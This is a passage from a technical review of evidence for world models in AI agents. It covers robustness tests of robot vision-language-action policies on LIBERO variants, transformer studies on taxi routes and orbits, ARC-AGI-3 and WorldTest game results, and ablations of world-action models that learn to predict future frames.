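| Study | Persistence | Prediction | Action | Use |
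|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | Not tested: every move stays in the input | Yes, for legal moves | Partly: the board it represents reflects the discs each move flips | Yes |
| Shai and colleagues | Not tested: every symbol stays in the input | Yes, beyond the next symbol | Not applicable: nobody acts | Not shown |
| Ehrlich and colleagues | Not tested: every output stays in the input | Yes | Partly: beliefs about one agent depend on what the other does | Yes, for some processes |
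| OpenVLA | No: the policy sees only the current step | Some | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sokoban agents | Not tested: the whole board is visible | Yes | Largely | Yes |
| Grant and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Yes, for movements and goals |

The evidence is weakest in the persistence column, and persistence matters a great deal for a game agent. The blind navigation agents described earlier remembered places they could no longer sense, but they had no sight or language. The Sokoban agents passed the tests of prediction and use, but nothing was hidden from them. Researchers could test a language-model policy for all three by putting an object in one of two boxes, waiting until the last image of it had left the context window, and then editing the remembered location. A policy with a persistent predictive state should then open the other box and change its prediction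 of what each box contains.

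## Evidence from behaviour in changed and unfamiliar worlds

Researchers can also test for a world model by changing the environment and observing how the agent's behaviour responds. Suppose a robot has learned to put a mug on a plate. If it models its world, it should adjust its movement when the mug is moved ten centimetres to the left, but not when the tablecloth is swapped. If it has memorised movements and the images that go with them, it will probably reach for the mug's old position, and the new tablecloth may also cause errors.

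A test of a robot arm that picks up a mug should move the mug as well as change the tablecloth, because an arm that blindly replays one movement would still succeed if only the tablecloth changed. Adjusting to the moved mug is also limited evidence of prediction, since a reactive policy could find the mug in the image and move towards it. Success is stronger evidence when the change involves something the image doesn't settle, such as how the mug's weight will affect the lift.

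Failure is also ambiguous, because the agent may see badly, forget what it saw, explore too little to discover a rule, or be unable to make the right movement.

### Changing a familiar scene

Most of these tests modify LIBERO, the simulated robot-arm benchmark described earlier, which has 130 tasks with 50 demonstrations each. Several vision-language-action models now succeed on about 97 per cent or more of attempts. Zhou, Xu and colleagues point out in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) that the test tasks are the training tasks, with the objects moved so slightly that the change is hard to see. A lookup program might therefore do well. *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026) describes such a program for comparison. It finds the recorded moments most similar to the current one and combines the actions that followed them.

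*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven things about the tasks, one at a time, and tested ten models, some of them variants of one another. The table gives the average success rate of all ten models and the individual rates for OpenVLA-OFT (a later version of OpenVLA) and π0 (the predecessor of π0.5).

| What changed | Average of ten | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91% | 97% | 94% |
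| Background textures | 68% | 92% | 79% |
| Wording of the instruction | 65% | 82% | 61% |
| Lighting | 61% | 86% | 80% |
| Extra objects, or target moved | 61% | 77% | 70% |
| Image noise and blur | 51% | 77% | 79% |
| Arm's starting pose | 31% | 37% | 7% |
| Camera position | 28% | 60% | 16% |

Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest doubled the camera's usual distance or rotated it by tens of degrees. A person could still do the task from such an image, but training on a single viewpoint does not require a network to learn how.

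The row for objects combines two changes that should have opposite effects. When Fei and colleagues tested them separately, extra objects made little difference to five of the models, while moving the target lowered success considerably. Zhou and colleagues measured how far an object could move before the models failed. Success fell to zero for OpenVLA and π0 once the object moved more than 0.2 of the simulator's units, while π0.5 still succeeded sometimes at shifts up to about 0.4. The arm often went to where the object had been in the demonstrations.

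The models did use their cameras, since success fell almost to zero when every camera image was blacked out. When Fei and colleagues blacked out only the camera that views the whole scene and left the one on the robot's wrist, three models still succeeded 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 per cent of the time. Not every such policy returns to the old position, either. The real robot arm in the previous section found a moved object as long as nobody interfered with its activations. Policies seem to rely on memorised positions to different degrees, and they do so more when the demonstrations hardly vary.

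### Instructions that no longer fit the scene

Zhou and colleagues also gave models instructions that were meaningless or did not match the scene. In a task about putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket, they replaced the instruction with strings such as "xxx", and the robot arm made nearly the same movement as before. When they replaced the bottle with a tin of alphabet soup but still asked for salad dressing, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its hand where the bottle usually stood.

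These examples come from individual tasks, but Fei and colleagues found a similar pattern in success rates. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the tasks that involve picking out an object, and much worse only on the long tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success dropped nearly to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task. The fairly small drop in the table for reworded instructions is therefore poor evidence that the models understand them.

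Training explains much of this. If a scene x always comes with the same instruction g in the demonstrations, then on that data

π(a | x, g) = π(a | x)

and a policy that ignores the instruction has as low a cloning loss as one that reads it. The instruction reduces the loss only if the same scene appears with several different ones. This may be why π0.5, in the experiments of the previous section, failed nearly every time on one set of tasks when its prompt was blank.

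The policy's behaviour with the missing bottle deserves a similar allowance, because it never had a chance to learn to stop. None of the demonstrations included a case where the right response was to do nothing. Still, a policy that used a prediction of what its hand would close on should behave differently when nothing is there.

Models sometimes also failed to combine skills they had learned separately. One model could put a bowl on a stove and turn the stove on, but consistently failed when a single instruction asked for both. This failure is weaker evidence of memorisation, because a longer task also requires more memory and gives errors more time to accumulate.

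### Newer models and more varied training

Some of the failures are easy to repair. Fei and colleagues collected more than 20,000 successful attempts in altered scenes and further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its overall score on their benchmark rose from 67.9 to 79.5 per cent, and its score with a moved camera from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent. The camera failures evidently came mostly from a narrow range of training images, so they are weak evidence about whether the policy could predict anything.

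However, the repair works by making the changes familiar. The same automated process produced the training and test scenes, so the result doesn't show how the policy would handle a kind of change that process didn't include. In a separate test of the original OpenVLA-OFT, two changes at once hurt performance more than would be expected from their separate effects.

Changes to the arm's starting pose were harder to fix, with success rising only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent. Part of the problem seems to be motor control. A hand approaching a handle from the left needs different commands from one approaching from the right, even if both make the same movement relative to the handle. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a policy that uses its observations to choose a local frame for its movements, instead of expressing them in fixed world coordinates. It succeeded 66.0 per cent of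 the time with altered starting poses and 69.7 per cent with a moved camera. The policies also differ in other ways, but a large gain from changing how movements are represented is hard to attribute to better knowledge of the world.

Other newer models show the same unevenness. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) reports a method that made a policy much less sensitive to visual changes but did not fix its failures with language and starting poses. In *Foresight Without Seeing*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report an overall score of 77.6 per cent on LIBERO-Plus for a world-action model, the kind of policy the next section covers.

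*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested GR00T N1.7 under changes at three levels of severity. As the camera moved further, success fell from 63 to 46 to 29 per cent. As the reported position of the robot's hand became less accurate, success fell from 59.5 to 33.5 to 16.5 per cent. Paraphrased instructions had almost no effect at any level, but heavy misspelling lowered success to 42.5 per cent. With more distracting objects, success rose from 72 to 81.5 per cent, so a higher severity level was not always harder.

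### The same object, but heavier

Changing an object's weight is a better test of prediction, because the policy has to anticipate how the object will behave when the arm lifts it. Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, made containers in LIBERO heavier without changing their shape or position, increasing a carton of milk from 31.7 to 308.9 grams, for example. The cue was in the instruction for closed containers, as in "full carton of milk", and in the image for open ones, which showed coffee in a mug or soup in a bowl.

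To see whether the policies lifted differently, Xu compared the ten commands that began as the hand closed:

R = average difference between the two conditions ÷ average difference between repeated runs of the same condition

If repeated runs differ by 2 millimetres per step, and runs with a full carton also differ from runs with an ordinary one by 2 millimetres per step, R is 1 and the extra weight has made no detectable difference. If the full and ordinary runs differed by 2.8 millimetres instead, R would be 1.4.

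Most R values for the six policies were close to 1, and the exceptions had little to do with weight. One policy, SmolVLA, lifted more slowly when the instruction mentioned a full carton, with an R of 1.38 for vertical movement. But it also slowed down for "carton of milk" and "empty carton of milk", when the weight hadn't changed. Two others lifted faster when shown a full container, whereas people lift heavier objects more slowly.

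Success fell for every policy, but with closed containers most of the drop came from the wording of the instruction. SmolVLA's success fell from 71 to 12 per cent with full containers, but across all six policies a full container lowered success by at most eight percentage points more than the word "empty" in the instruction did when the weight was unchanged. With open containers, where the instruction stayed the same, π0.5's success fell from 90 to 77 per cent.

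The policies had little chance to learn better from LIBERO, which gives every object the same density, so weight in the demonstrations depends only on size. The measurement covers only the start of the lift, so it can't show whether a policy would correct its grip after the object slipped. The test does show that whatever the underlying language models knew about full cartons being heavy did not affect how the arm began the lift.

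### Correct directions from an impossible map

A robot can fail because it sees or moves badly, but a model that only predicts sequences of symbols can't fail for those reasons. Vafa and colleagues, whose 2024 work on Othello appears in the previous section, also trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models nearly always proposed a legal next turn and usually produced a valid route to the destination.

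A model's ability to choose legal next turns is weak evidence that it has learned a map. On a street with 100 corners, where the only moves are "east" and "west", a model that ignores its position and picks either direction with equal probability makes a legal move 99 per cent of the time if its starting points are spread evenly. It errs only at the two ends, where half its moves are illegal.

Vafa and colleagues therefore used two stricter measures, based on a theorem about machines with a finite number of states. According to the theorem, two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations.

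- Compression: histories that end in the same place should allow the same continuations. Starting from corner 1, "east" and "east, east, west" both end at corner 2, so the model should accept the same moves after either.
- Distinction: histories that end in different places should differ in some continuation. Corners 2 and 3 allow the same next move, but "west, west" is possible only from corner 3.

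Because the coin-tossing model treats all corners alike, it passes the compression test but fails the distinction test. A model that estimated its position from the number of moves made so far would fail the compression test.

The taxi model trained on the shortest routes passed the compression test only about 10 per cent of the time, although a probe could read the current intersection from its activations about nine times in ten. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' routes contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. These errors affected navigation, and forcing detours at about one turn in a hundred reduced one model's share of valid routes from nearly 100 per cent to about two thirds.

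As with Othello, models trained on random drives did much better on these measures than models trained on efficient ones. Efficient drivers rarely go out of their way, so their routes leave out much of the map. Demonstrations by skilled game players may similarly leave out much of the game.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues turned from street navigation to orbits, training a transformer on simulated planetary systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, and looked at how it applied what it had learned to new cases. A similar test for a street-navigation model would be to tell it that there is a bakery after "east" and check whether it also expects one after "east, east, west", which leads to the same place.

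Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The formulas that best fitted the transformer's predictions did not resemble this law, and they changed with the sample of planetary systems. A comparison model that received the true state did yield the correct law, so the small amount of extra training did not cause the failure.

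However, it is possible to predict an orbit without calculating a force. Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits decades before Newton explained them. The result is good evidence that the transformer hadn't organised its knowledge around Newton's law, but it could still have tracked position and velocity well enough to predict the next position. Both studies also used networks trained from scratch on one kind of sequence, so they don't settle what a large pretrained model can do.

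### Games that come without rules

Interactive puzzles test whether an agent can build a model of a world it has never seen. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 games from the ARC Prize Foundation, nobody tells the player the controls, the rules or the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games designed to make reasoning the main difficulty. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and the player has at most five keys, an undo command and a click. The game waits for each move, so slow thinking and clumsy control matter little. The games also avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols.

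The score rewards learning from few moves. If a strong but typical human player needs h moves for a level and the model needs a, the model earns

level score = (h ÷ a)²

with a cap for models that beat people. Twice the human number of moves earns 25 per cent, and ten times earns 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first contributes one fifteenth of the total. A model that finishes only that level, in twice the human number of moves, scores 1.7 per cent. Scores close to zero can therefore include some learning.

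Progress in 2026 was very fast. What the models could carry from one move to the next also varied.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Score | Kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | Its written reply |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | No private reasoning |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | Notes it chose to keep |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 99.9% | Hidden reasoning, with older material condensed |
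| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 97.72% | Not stated |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 99.09% | Not stated |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 100.00% | Not stated |

The November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't list costs or settings beside them. Smaller models on the same list still score low. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82 per cent in October, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81 per cent.

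Memory accounts for much of the difference between the two Astra results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two memory arrangements at each reasoning setting. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 35.2 per cent when it kept only its notes and 96.7 per cent when the system preserved its hidden state. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar dispute over the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8 per cent in a set-up that discarded its reasoning after each action. A model can therefore score low because it fails to retain rules it has already worked out.

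Poor vision is a less convincing explanation. Researchers studied three of the public games and then built a harness, a program that gives a model tools and a strategy. In a variant of another game, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent, so the model could read the grid and enter moves correctly. In yet another game, the model scored 0.0 per cent with and without the harness. The model lacked a way to find out how an unfamiliar game worked, and people could supply one for some games but not all.

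Astra's better result cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the test set, and its worse result cost $26,098. Human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels when it ran at its highest reasoning setting with its hidden state preserved.

Astra's notes are unusually direct evidence of a world model. They record where objects are, what the controls do and which moves should follow, in a shorthand that ARC Prize compares to algebra. In a separate setup where it could run code, Astra wrote programs to simulate a maze with moving guards, and another program to check its predictions against what happened. Such a simulation predicts the effects of actions and persists when the view changes. But Astra wrote this model in text and code during play, so it doesn't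 show that the network's weights already contained one. ARC Prize also didn't report testing whether Astra uses the notes, which would mean altering a rule in them and seeing whether its next moves changed to match.

These results may not transfer to an agent that has to press keys in real time, because the games are deterministic, have fixed goals and wait for the player. Developers could also train models on similar games of their own. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this domain-specific overfitting, and it can't be detected from a score alone.

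### Exploring first and taking the test later

ARC-AGI-3 rewards winning, so a player can succeed without understanding the parts of a game that don't matter for the goal. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning* (Warrier et al., 2025) introduces WorldTest, which is designed to check for broader knowledge. The agent first explores an environment with no goal or score, and without knowing what the later test will be. It then takes the test in a related environment.

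AutumnBench applies this method to 43 small grid worlds, with three tasks for each: filling in a hidden part of the screen, planning a series of moves to a given goal, and noticing when a rule has changed. The last is especially hard to pass with memorised movements. For example, if seeds normally grow when water touches them and then one doesn't, an agent has reason to notice only if it expected the seed to grow.

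Warrier and colleagues compared 517 people with Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. People did better overall, and giving the models more computation helped in some worlds but not others. Some of the gap came from exploration. People more often restarted a world, which let them repeat an experiment from the same starting point, and more often waited to see what would happen if they did nothing. A model that rarely does either may answer badly because it hasn't collected the evidence it needs. All three models are older than those in the ARC-AGI-3 table, so the result is weak evidence of how GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2 would do.

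## Policies trained to predict as well as to act

The behaviour-cloning loss depends only on the demonstrator's action, so a policy can reach a low loss without learning to predict the action's effects. Every recording also shows what happened next, and world-action models learn to predict this as well as the action. Most of the experiments so far use robot arms, though the method could apply equally to games.

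### Two objectives

Lu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control*, define the two kinds of policy by what they output. Let h be the history, g the instruction, a the next chunk of actions and o′ the observations that follow. Then:

Vision-language-action model: learns p(a | h, g), with loss L = L_action

World-action model: learns p(a, o′ | h, g), with loss L = L_action + λ × L_world

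L_action is the cloning loss, or its flow-matching equivalent. L_world measures the error in the prediction, and λ sets how much that error counts. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?*, use

L_world = 1 − cos(ẑ, z)

where z is a list of features that a fixed image network extracts from the real future frames, and ẑ is the policy's prediction of that list. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. With λ = 0.1, a prediction with a cosine of 0.8 adds 0.02 to the loss.

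There are two routes to a joint prediction of actions and observations:

p(a | h, g) × p(o′ | h, a)

p(o′ | h, g) × p(a | h, o′)

The upper line is a policy followed by a forward model, which predicts the effect of a given action. The lower line starts with a prediction of the future and then uses an inverse dynamics model to find actions that would lead to it.

Only p(o′ | h, a) is a world model as defined at the start. p(o′ | h, g) describes only what usually happens when a demonstrator pursues the goal, a limit that also weakened the evidence from OpenVLA. Many world-action models learn only p(o′ | h, g), so despite their name, their training loss doesn't require them to learn a world model.

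### Three ways to use a prediction

Some systems generate video of a predicted future and derive actions from it. DreamZero builds on a pretrained video generator, which has learned from large amounts of footage how objects tend to move. Lu and colleagues' survey reports that DreamZero adapted to a new robot with only about 30 minutes of data from that robot. However, generating video is slow, and the policy may act on mistakes in the generated frames.

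Other systems predict compressed features, which leave out much of the detail that doesn't matter for control. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) describes a policy that predicts the features of V-JEPA 2, a network trained to predict missing parts of videos. Its action generator uses these predicted features along with features of past images. In some training batches, the developers hide both from the action generator so that it doesn't rely on them too heavily. On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator with 50 tasks for two-armed robots, the policy succeeded 83.2 per cent of the time in randomised scenes, compared with 76.8 per cent for π0.5. On the longest tasks, the rates were 79.2 and 67.4 per cent. The policy responded about 19 times as fast as a video-generating system with a similar success rate.

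A third group uses prediction only in training. Training on the predictor's errors updates the network it shares with the action generator, and the developers remove the predictor before the policy acts. The policy can then run as fast as an ordinary vision-language-action model, which makes the method attractive for agents that must play in real time.

### A comparison with the same network and data

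These systems usually differ in so many ways that their scores don't show what prediction contributes. Ma and colleagues therefore built four designs around the same two-billion-parameter vision-language model, with the same demonstrations, world loss, value of λ and training schedule. In their main comparison, they trained every predictor to match features from DINOv3, an image network, at 4, 8, 12 and 16 time steps into the future.

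- Alignment: a small network predicts the future from the language model's own representation of the image. The developers discard it after training.
- Query: 16 extra tokens gather information for the prediction, and the action generator reads them.
- Parallel predictor: a separate 28-layer network runs beside the language model, and the action generator reads its activity at every layer.
- External predictor: a separate 12-layer network produces a finished prediction, which the action generator then reads.

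The table gives each policy's success rates and response time. The long-task column comes from RoboTwin without changes to the scenes, and the moving-object column comes from DOMINO, a simulator in which the target slides across a tabletop.

| Design | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | Long tasks | Moving objects | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 96.7% | 71.8% | 30.7% | 10.6% | 103 ms |
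| Alignment | 98.6% | 74.1% | 48.8% | 11.9% | 103 ms |
| Query | 97.6% | 72.9% | 57.0% | 13.5% | 105 ms |
| Parallel predictor | 97.9% | 76.2% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 136 ms |
| External predictor | 98.2% | 74.7% | 47.2% | 15.1% | 119 ms |

All four designs succeeded more often than the action-only policy on every test in the table, with large gains on long tasks. Alignment responded as fast as the action-only policy, and the other three were slower. All four also did better on a physical arm, where average success over four tasks rose from 45.0 per cent to between 56.3 and 73.8 per cent. With moving objects, where prediction should matter most, even the best design failed more than five times in six.

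The gains mostly disappeared when Ma and colleagues trained the policies in clean RoboTwin scenes and tested them with new clutter, lighting and textures. The action-only policy succeeded 12.7 per cent of the time, and the four designs that also predict succeeded between 11.8 and 14.8 per cent of the time. On LIBERO-Plus, the parallel predictor's success rate rose most when the cameras were moved, from 48.2 to 59.7 per cent. It rose only from 51.4 to 53.5 per cent when the starting poses were altered. Learning to predict seems to have improved the policy's visual perception more than its ability to adapt its movements.

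Part of the parallel predictor's advantage also has nothing to do with the future. It adds parameters and gives the policy DINOv3 features of the current image. Ma and colleagues separated these effects on LIBERO-Plus:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Actions only | 71.8% |
| Actions only, with DINOv3 features of the current image | 72.5% |
| Parallel network, no world loss | 73.6% |
| Parallel network, trained to output current features | 74.0% |
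| Parallel network, trained to predict future features | 76.2% |

The full design scores 4.4 percentage points higher than a network trained on actions only, but only 2.2 points higher than one trained on features of the present. When Ma and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, the full design's scores had a standard deviation of 1.0 point, so the 2.2-point gain is plausible but uncertain. The gain over actions only is better supported, with averages of 76.4 per cent for the full design and 71.4 per cent for actions only.

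Training a policy to predict can also lower its success rate. With a quarter of the LIBERO demonstrations, the query design succeeded 70.1 per cent of the time, compared with 84.9 per cent for training on actions only. The two designs with separate predictors still did slightly better than training on actions only. When Ma and colleagues added the designs to π0.5, which had already been trained on a lot of robot data, alignment lowered its RoboTwin success from 69.1 to 63.6 per cent. Reducing λ to 0.01 made the drop smaller but didn't eliminate it. Ma and colleagues suspect that the world loss distorts visual features that the pretrained policy depends on. The parallel and external predictors, which disturb those features less, raised its success to 71.3 and 71.7 per cent.

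Without any world loss, π0.5 succeeded at 68.2 per cent of long tasks in clean scenes, and the best of the four designs raised this only to 68.6 per cent. π0.5 may already have learned much of what prediction taught the smaller policy, because it was trained on more demonstrations. In randomised scenes, though, the parallel predictor raised π0.5's success on long tasks from 39.0 to 47.2 per cent.

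Ma and colleagues found no design that was best in every setting. Their results favour a separate predictor for tasks with moving objects or for adapting a pretrained robot policy, and alignment when response speed matters and the policy is built from an ordinary vision-language model.

### What to predict, and how far ahead

Results depend on the choice of features as well as the design. DINOv3 and SigLIP features, which mainly capture what objects are and where they lie in the image, helped in all four of Ma and colleagues' designs. With V-JEPA 2.1 features, the parallel predictor reached its best LIBERO-Plus score, 77.8 per cent, but the external predictor scored 70.7 per cent, below the action-only policy.

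Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PreWAM*, also got the best overall robustness from DINOv3. They then changed what the policy had to predict about those features. Like the OpenVLA probes, PreWAM has to predict the change, D̂, so that it gains nothing by copying the present:

Ẑᵢ₊ₕ = Zᵢ + D̂ᵢ,ₕ

Here Zᵢ is the feature map at moment i, and h (in this formula only) is the number of sampled moments ahead. Separate parts of the loss compare the predicted future and the predicted change with the real ones. The policy predicts over short, medium and long intervals, and the loss averages over them.

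| Training | LIBERO, long tasks | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| No world loss | 92.6% | 72.7% |
| Predict the future directly | 95.0% | 76.6% |
| Predict the change, one interval | 95.0% | 77.7% |
| Predict the change, several intervals | 97.0% | 79.1% |

Most of the gain on LIBERO-Plus came from adding a world loss, and the later refinements together added 2.5 points. Pretraining on robot demonstrations and human videos mattered more than either. Without it, the full design reached only 65.9 per cent. Cloning couldn't have used the human videos, because they have no action labels, but a world loss can learn from them because they show what happens next. This is an important practical argument for a world loss, since unlabelled video is far more plentiful than recordings of robots.

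On a physical two-armed robot, Chi and colleagues' policy completed 61.7 per cent of its attempts at three tasks, compared with 68.3 per cent for π0.5. With 20 attempts per task, this difference could easily be due to chance. Chi and colleagues' policy did better than π0.5 at the first stage of each task, such as lifting a block.

### A loss that includes the action

In Ma and colleagues' designs, no predictor receives a proposed action. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *FutureNav*, do include one. Their agent follows spoken-style directions through digital copies of buildings, choosing to go forward, turn left, turn right or stop. They train four outputs together:

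L = L_policy + 0.1 × (L_forward + L_inverse + L_future)

The policy output chooses the next action. The forward output predicts features of the next view from the current view and the demonstrator's action. The inverse output identifies the action taken between two successive views. The future output predicts the next view without receiving the action. Zhang and colleagues normally run only the policy output when the agent moves through a building.

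| Outputs trained | Success in unfamiliar buildings |
|---|---|
| Policy | 50.1% |
| Policy and inverse | 50.8% |
| Policy and future | 51.6% |
| Policy and forward | 53.0% |
| All four | 55.1% |

The forward output helped most, which fits the idea that predicting the effects of particular actions is more useful than predicting what usually happens. But it beat the future output by only 1.4 points over 1,839 test routes, which is too small a difference to confirm that idea. The five-point gain from using all four outputs is much clearer. The full system also learned faster, matching the policy-only agent's final success after about 63 per cent of the training.

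Even the forward output is trained only on actions that demonstrators took. Demonstrators rarely walk into walls, so the training data contain few examples of what happens when they do.

The best features were also different here. Features from VGGT, a network that recovers a scene's three-dimensional layout, gave 55.1 per cent, compared with 51.8 per cent for DINO features. In Ma and colleagues' robot-arm tests, VGGT features helped some designs and harmed another. Three-dimensional layout is probably more useful for navigating a building than for picking up a cup.

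### Erasing the future

A policy can benefit from learning to predict without using its predictions when it acts. *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* tests this in Fast-WAM, a world-action model that learns to predict future frames during training but doesn't generate any when it acts. Its video network processes the current image, and its action network reads from each of the video network's 30 layers.

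Linear probes predicted the coming change in the scene better from Fast-WAM's activations than from those of an otherwise identical model trained without future frames, and the advantage grew in deeper layers.

The researchers then removed the information in four steps:

1. They calculated how much of the coming change could be predicted from the demonstrated action and the robot's current position, and subtracted it. The remainder, r, is what the future contains beyond the robot's own movement.
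2. In each layer, they found the directions U, between 128 and 192 of them out of 3,072, from which a probe could read r.
3. They removed those directions from each activation x, replacing it with x − UUᵀ(x − μ), where μ is the layer's average. They did this in four neighbouring layers at a time, and only in the copy that the action network reads, so the video network itself ran normally.
4. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions with similar variance.

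After the erasure, probes could no longer recover r from the altered features. The table shows how much the robot's actions changed, where 1 is the change caused by starting the action network from different random noise.

| Layers erased | Future directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 8–11 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 14–17 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 18–21 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 22–25 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 26–29 | 1.06 | 0.90 |

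The researchers call the two kinds of erasure nearly indistinguishable and conclude that the action network barely uses what the video network has learned about the future. "Nearly indistinguishable" is too strong for layers 18 to 21, where erasing the future moved the actions about three quarters further than erasing random directions did. Even there, the error relative to the demonstrated actions rose by similar amounts, 11 per cent in one case and 9 per cent in the other, so the researchers seem right that the action network uses this information only weakly.

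Two details of the method also limit the result. The researchers subtracted whatever the action explains, so the erasure left in place any prediction that amounts to "my arm will move left", which may be the most useful kind for a cloned policy. And they erased only four layers at a time, so the action network could still have used similar information from the other layers.

Other measurements help explain why the use is weak. In deep layers, the action loss depends mostly on the gripper and the object it is handling, while the future loss depends on the whole scene, including the background. The two losses also depend on nearly separate directions in the activations. In layer 20, a probe that used only the eight directions that matter most for the action predicted the future with an R² of 0.53, compared with 0.75 for eight random directions.

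### Giving the action network better access

The remedy, RelayWAM, adds layers between the two networks that total 35 million parameters, less than 0.6 per cent of the original model's size. For each step of the planned movement, these layers form a token from the current draft of the action, the instruction and the robot's position, then add relevant information from the video network. The action network takes these tokens as input. When the researchers repeated the erasure on RelayWAM, the actions changed markedly if the erasure was in layers 12 to 20.

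The researchers trained the model with and without each component. The table gives success on LIBERO-Plus.

| | No future prediction in training | Future prediction in training |
|---|---|---|
| Original connection | 46.3% | 51.5% |
| Relay layers | 56.4% | 72.0% |

Learning to predict added 5.2 points with the original connection and 15.6 with the relay. This supports the explanation that much of the information had gone unused because access to it was poor. The relay also added 10.1 points without prediction, so some of its benefit comes from reading the image better. On LIBERO-PRO, the relay made much less difference to the gain from prediction, which was 3.7 points without it and 4.9 with it.

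Future prediction raised the original model's success rate on the ordinary LIBERO tasks from 81.9 to 97.6 per cent, even though the erasure test showed that its action network hardly used the predicted information. Prediction had probably improved the rest of the network's features.

Huang and colleagues found a similar combined effect with another design. They gave a video network slots for future frames, filled with random noise, and let the action network read the activity in those slots after a single pass. This raised success on LIBERO-Plus from 53.6 to 58.5 per cent. Training some extra tokens to match a compact description of how the scene changed between the current image and a later one gave 54.8 per cent alone, and 76.7 per cent when combined with the first method. The action network apparently needs both access to the predictions and training that makes them emphasise changes relevant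 to the task.

### Ordinary policies against world-action models

The gains in these experiments come from comparing a network with a modified version of itself. Comparisons between the two families of policy are less favourable to prediction. *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* gives these scores under changed conditions, where a dash means that it reports none:

| Policy | Predicts the future? | LIBERO-Plus | LIBERO-PRO |
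|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | No | 53.6% | 44.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | No | 69.6% | – |
| π0.5 | No | – | 53.2% |
| Fast-WAM | In training only | 51.5% | 40.7% |
| OpenWAM-α | In training and while acting | 69.2% | – |
| RelayWAM | In training only | 72.0% | 44.7% |

The averages don't show that each policy did better on a different kind of change. When LIBERO-PRO moved the objects, π0.5 succeeded 20.8 per cent of the time and RelayWAM 1.4 per cent. RelayWAM did better when the task changed, with 18.8 per cent against 0.8 per cent for π0.5. Training on future frames therefore didn't stop RelayWAM from reaching for an object's old position.

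Chi and colleagues compared π0.5 with their own world-action model. On a newer version of the benchmark, π0.5 scored slightly higher when the scene changed before the attempt (66.7 against 64.0 per cent) and when something changed during it (73.8 against 70.1). On LIBERO-PRO itself, their model beat π0.5 by 58.7 to 53.2 per cent. They also list Fast-WAM at 51.4 per cent on LIBERO-PRO, more than ten points above the figure in the table, so small differences between papers mean little.

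World-action models are therefore not more robust as a class. They differ so much in their pretrained networks, robot data and action generators that training with a world loss does not by itself determine how robust they are. In a real-world apple-picking test under coloured lights, for example, RelayWAM succeeded in 70 per cent of 20 attempts and Fast-WAM in 15 per cent, while DM0.5, an ordinary policy with extensive robot pretraining, succeeded in 75 per cent.

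### Why prediction may help only in training

A prediction made from the history and the instruction can't tell the action generator anything that the history and instruction didn't already contain. If ẑ is the prediction, then

p(a | h, g, ẑ) = p(a | h, g)

The prediction can still put the information in a form that is easier to use. But if training has already taught the network to represent the information in that form, generating the prediction at every step mostly adds delay.

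During training, however, the real future frames do contain new information. In Ma and colleagues' LIBERO experiments, each example supplies a chunk of eight actions, but the feature targets cover 64 regions of the image at four future moments. To predict these features, a network has to distinguish objects that are likely to move from those that will stay still. A cloning loss on actions encourages this much less. Ma and colleagues' control with current features as targets is weak evidence that extra targets alone add little, because the parallel network receives those same features as input and could do well by copying them.

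Some policies use their predictions while acting. *Learning to Use Imagination* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports 500 trials on a physical robot with a model that generates future features and actions together. When the action network was prevented from reading the imagined future, a larger share of failures came while the robot was searching for an object or approaching it, and a smaller share came during contact, such as grasping. Disturbing predictions of the distant future mainly affected the approach, while disturbing predictions of the near future mainly affected contact. The shares of failures don't show how much the predictions improved overall success, but the results suggest that a policy should rely less on imagined futures once its hand is touching something and small errors matter.

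An agent that chooses actions by their consequences needs a prediction for each action it might take and a way to judge the predicted results. It can compare these results while acting, which is slow, or compare them many times during training until it learns to choose the better action without the comparison.

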